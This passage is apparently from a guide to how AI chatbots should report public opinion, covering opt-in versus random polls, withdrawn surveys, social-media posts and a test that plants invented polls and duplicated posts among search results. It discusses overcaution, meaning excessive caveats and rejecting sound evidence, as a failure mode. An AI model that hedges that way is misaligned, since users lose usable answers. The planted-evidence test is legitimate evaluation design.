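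The answer includes the last sentence because some supporters might change their minds if free buses meant higher taxes. It leaves out the other two sources because neither changes the conclusion. If newspapers had widely reported the 61% figure, the model should add a sentence explaining why it used the lower one, since the user may have seen the 61%.

A voice assistant should give a shorter answer, such as "Probably. In a September poll of randomly chosen adults, 54% supported free buses and 34% opposed them." This keeps the population, date and recruitment method but leaves out the pollster, range and exact wording, which the user can ask for.

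### When there is no random-sample poll

If the search finds only the opt-in poll and the posts, the model should not use the usual margin-of-error formula, which would give 2 points but does not apply to volunteers. The best guide to the range is how far opt-in polls on similar questions have been from random-sample ones. Until a developer has measured that gap, 10 points either side is a reasonable default for a common opinion among all adults. Pew's opt-in survey missed turnout by 7 points, and samples from rival suppliers have differed by 10 points or more on voting.

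> More people probably support free buses than oppose them. In an online poll of 2,000 adults in Marland on 20 and 21 September 2026, 61% supported making local bus travel free for everyone and 29% opposed it. The pollster, Panelway (link to its report), questioned people who had signed up to take surveys for rewards, and they may differ from the public. True support could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

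The resulting range, 51% to 71%, includes the 54% that the random-sample poll found in the first version of the example, while a range of 2 points would have excluded it.

A model that has only the posts should not give a percentage for the public. If supporters wrote ten times as many posts per person as opponents, 85% of posts would be favourable even though only 36% of people with a view were in favour. The imbalance was even larger in the net neutrality consultation, where supporters of the rules were roughly 90 times as likely as opponents to write an individual comment.

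> I couldn't find a poll on free buses in Marland, so I don't know how many people there want them. Most of the recent posts I found were in favour. Supporters mainly mentioned the cost of living, while opponents worried about crowding and higher taxes. People who post about a subject often differ from those who don't, so these posts don't tell us what most people think.

The model leaves out the 85% because many readers would remember the number and forget the warning. If the user had asked what people were posting, the model could have given the figure, along with how it found the posts and how many accounts wrote them.

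Some users will want a guess anyway. Even the best direct estimates in Bang and colleagues' tests had a margin of about 14 points. If the model's best guess is 55%, it could add:

> My rough guess is that between 40% and 70% of adults would support it. This is not a poll result.

Such a wide range can't show which side is ahead, so it is rarely worth giving unless the user asks. The label should be in the same sentence as the number or the next one, because a user who copies the number into an article may leave out a disclaimer at the end of a long answer.

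| Evidence available | What the model should give |
|---|---|
| Recent random-sample poll of the right population | The percentages and a range |
| Several independent random-sample polls with similar questions | Their average and a range |
| Random-sample poll from several years ago | The percentages, with the year first, and any major event since |
| Opt-in poll on a common opinion among all adults | The percentages, the recruitment method and a wide range |
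| Opt-in poll on a rare belief or a small group | No percentage, and a short explanation of why |
| Posts, comments or petitions | A description of who is saying what |
| Poll that nobody can trace, or that the pollster has withdrawn | No figure, and an explanation if the user mentions it |
| Nothing relevant | "I don't know", and a labelled estimate if the user wants one |

Before using the table, the model has to decide which population the user means. It can usually assume adults in the user's country and say so. It should ask first only if the likely meanings would lead to different answers. For example, a candidate for office who asks about "people" may need figures for registered voters.

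### Withdrawn polls and copied tables

Before quoting a poll, a model should search for the pollster's name with words such as "withdrawn", "retracted" or "fabricated". This would now catch both the churchgoing survey and Wedgewood's polls, but it can't catch a fake that nobody has exposed.

Checking whether a poll has been corrected or withdrawn matters most when the user brings up its findings. If someone asks why so many young people in England are returning to church, the model should say that the Bible Society withdrew the survey behind that claim in March 2026, after YouGov found fraudulent responses. Saying nothing about the survey would leave the user believing it. A model that can't search should give the poll's date and, if the result is surprising, say that it hasn't checked for a later correction.

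The model should trace copies of a poll back to the pollster's own report and cite that, because tables of polls often omit the question's wording and how respondents were recruited. Chatbots often cite secondary sources on other election questions. In *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026), a conversation about an audit of chatbots by the American advocacy group States United, the group's president, Joanna Lydgate, says that Wikipedia accounted for more than 12% of the links the chatbots cited.

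Luis Lozada, who joined her in that conversation, runs Democracy Works, which supplies AI companies with election data directly from the local authorities responsible for it. He has an interest in promoting such feeds, but one would also work well for polls. A feed of original poll reports could include each poll's recruitment method and mark any that were withdrawn. Every model using the feed would then receive the correction at once, though someone would still have to keep invented pollsters out.

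A link to the original report lets the user check a poll's wording and date, but it does not prove that the poll took place, since the report could also be fabricated. If the model can find a poll only in other people's tables, that is some reason to doubt it.

The audit also found that accuracy alone is a low standard. States United recorded error rates of 7% to 8% in its first round and no factual errors in its second, but when it asked who was running for governor in a few states, ChatGPT left out candidates almost 90% of the time. An answer about opinion can also be accurate but incomplete. For example, "In a poll, 61% supported free buses" omits the details a user needs to judge the result, even if the figure is correct.

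### Does this much caution help anyone?

One objection is that all these qualifications leave the user without a usable answer. Someone who asks a simple question and gets a paragraph on sampling may stop reading, or switch to a chatbot that just gives a figure like "74%". Askell and Carlsmith treat excessive caveats as a fault for similar reasons.

A model should keep a caveat only if it changes what the user can conclude. It can cut "Polls are not always accurate", which applies to every poll. It should keep "It may fall just short of a majority", because a user who wanted to write "most people support free buses" then knows not to. It should also begin its answer with the conclusion, as all the sample answers above do, including the one that begins by saying that no poll exists.

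This reply works less well on subjects that nobody has polled. "I don't know" is then the most accurate answer, and rewording it won't make it satisfying. Some users will find a made-up number elsewhere, and the risk of losing them to a less careful competitor gives a developer a commercial reason to let its model guess.

### Movements and people that polls miss

The rules could also lead a model to dismiss real movements, because new causes usually appear in posts, petitions and marches before pollsters ask about them. A model that relies only on polls might treat thousands of angry people as noise or bots.

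Under these rules, a model does not need to decide whether posts are fake, because it should avoid turning posts into a percentage even if all of them are genuine. It should call a campaign fake only if there is specific evidence, such as an admission, a court record or an investigation that explains its method, and it should require the same evidence whichever side the campaign supports. A model can also report actions that others have counted, such as attendance at a march or strike votes. "About 20,000 people marched in the capital on Saturday" is informative even though the marchers might be a tiny share of the public.

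The rules still favour opinions that someone has paid to measure. Governments, parties and companies can commission polls on questions that interest them, while a tenants' group usually can't. A model can then cite a percentage for the other side but can only describe the group's cause, and many readers will take the percentage more seriously. The model can point out that nobody has polled the public on the group's demand, but it can't supply the missing result.

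Polls also leave out some of the population. A sample drawn from home addresses misses people who are homeless or in prison, and a survey in one language misses those who do not speak it. For national figures the effect is usually small. If a poll misses 3% of adults and finds 54% support among the rest, support among all adults must be between 52% and 55%, whatever the missing people think. The range the model gives would already cover those figures comfortably.

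Leaving people out of a survey harms them much more when the question is about them. Even a group that the survey reaches may be too small to measure. If it makes up 1% of a sample of 1,000, the poll has about ten of its members, and the margin of error for the group is about 31 points. A model asked about a missing or very small group should look for a survey designed to reach it. Failing that, it can report what the group's members and organisations say, naming each source. This keeps the group's views in the answer, but an organisation's leaders may disagree with the people it represents. If the model listed every excluded group in every answer, the hedging objection would apply again.

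### Pollsters who err and respondents who are afraid

Established pollsters make mistakes too, as YouGov did with its churchgoing survey. Reputable polls can also err in the same direction, as in the 2026 Senate races. Rules that favour known firms could leave their errors unchallenged and shut out honest newcomers.

Part of the answer is that the rules give more weight to a pollster's methods than to its name. A model following them would not have quoted the churchgoing figure, despite YouGov's reputation, because the table advises against giving percentages from opt-in polls on rare behaviour among young people. The doubled margin also allows for some of the errors that even good pollsters make. A model can include a new firm's poll if the firm provides full disclosure and a supplier confirms that the work took place.

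But a chatbot can rarely contact a supplier, and a statement of methods is easy to fake. The model will therefore rely on reputation more than intended, and an honest new pollster may have to wait for others to vouch for it. The doubled margin is also based on average errors, so some polls will be off by more than that.

The rules are weakest in countries where the government controls polling or people fear the consequences of an honest answer. Suppose that 80% of respondents say they support the president. If every real supporter says so, but some of the others also claim to be supporters, then:

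stated support = true support + fraction of the others who hide their view × (1 − true support)

If a poll finds 80% support, true support could be much lower, because some people who don't support the proposal may say they do. If half of them do this, true support is 60%. If three quarters do, it is only 20%. The poll can't show which figure is closer to the truth, and a random sample or a small margin of error doesn't help.

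Researchers can give respondents some protection with a *list experiment*. They split the sample at random, show one half three harmless statements, and show the other half the same three plus "I support the president". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, the difference implies that 60% support the president. The method is imprecise, with a margin of error of 11 points when each half has 500 people and the standard deviation is 0.9.

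When people may be afraid to answer a poll honestly, a model should look for a study that estimates how many hid their views. If it finds none, it should describe the poll as a measure of what people were willing to say. It should also state who ran the poll and whether the government restricts polling. Anthropic's rule on calibrated confidence supports this, because under that rule Claude shouldn't treat a government's figure as certain just because it is official.

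But list experiments are uncommon, and people posting from inside the country may hide their views just as they may in the poll, since the authorities can read their posts. Exiles can speak freely but may differ greatly from people who stayed. The model may therefore have to give no estimate. That suits a government that suppresses polls to avoid embarrassing results, but it is better than repeating the government's 80% as fact.

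### An evaluation that penalises both mistakes

A good audit would plant invented polls and duplicated opinions among ordinary search results, then measure how often the model accepts false evidence and how often it rejects sound evidence. An audit that counted only how often the model repeated fake polls would give a perfect score to a model that rejected every poll.

The designers would invent towns and local proposals, and build a closed search engine with its own news stories, pollsters' websites, tables and posts. They would keep this material off the open web, though publishing it there would be simpler, because other chatbots might find the invented polls and repeat them.

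In each scenario, the designers decide which polls took place and who wrote the posts, and they have to include evidence of these facts for the model to find. For example, a real pollster in the scenario might have named staff and earlier work, while an invented one has neither.

| Planted material | Correct treatment |
|---|---|
| Sound poll with full details | Use it |
| Sound poll with a surprising result, from a little-known firm | Use it, and mention any missing details |
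| Invented poll from a firm with no traceable staff | Leave it out or warn about it |
| One sound poll in ten different tables | Count it once |
| Poll whose maker has withdrawn it on another page | Leave it out or report the withdrawal |
| 300 posts by 300 people who share a campaign slogan | Describe them as real supporters |
| 300 posts from five operators | Do not describe them as 300 people |

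The two main scores would be:

false acceptance rate = false items that the model presents as sound / all false items

false rejection rate = sound items that the model omits or wrongly calls doubtful / all sound items

A sound item should count as omitted only if it would have improved the answer. Otherwise the test would penalize a model for leaving out an opt-in poll when it had a better one.

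Suppose two models each face 200 false polls and 200 sound ones:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False polls accepted | 20 (10%) | 50 (25%) |
| Sound polls rejected | 80 (40%) | 20 (10%) |

Model A repeats fewer false polls than Model B but discards more sound ones, and false polls are much rarer in ordinary use than in this test. If 1% of the polls that models find are false, then among 1,000 polls Model A would repeat 1 false poll and discard 396 sound ones, while Model B would repeat 2 or 3 false polls and discard 99 sound ones. Model A would then be the better choice only if repeating a false poll did about 200 times as much harm as discarding a sound one. In a primary with only a few polls, one of them invented, Model A could be the better choice. Evaluators should therefore publish both error rates instead of a single combined score.

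To check whether duplicated posts sway a model, its designers can compare its answers before and after adding copies, as in the proposed test with fake comments. If adding 200 copies of one post changes the model's description of support from "mixed" to "overwhelming", the copies have misled it. Posts by 200 more real people should change how it describes the online debate, but it should still not give a percentage for the public as a whole.

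Every scenario should also run in a mirrored version, with the fake evidence favouring the other side. A model that catches invented polls showing opposition to a tax cut but accepts equivalent polls showing support has a political bias that would not show in the average rates.

People should read a sample of the model's answers, then write down what share of the public they think supports the proposal and how sure they are. This would expose hedging that a count of errors misses. A cautious answer has failed if its readers are no better informed than people who read nothing, even if every sentence in it is correct.

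With 200 items of each kind, a 10% rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, or more if many items resemble one another. The designers would need to keep some scenarios secret and write new ones regularly, or developers could train their models to recognise the test.

Some of the invented polls should have no flaw that a search could reveal, just as Wedgewood's had none for most of its existence. No model can reliably reject such polls, so a separate score should measure how much confidence a model places in a single poll that nobody else has confirmed.
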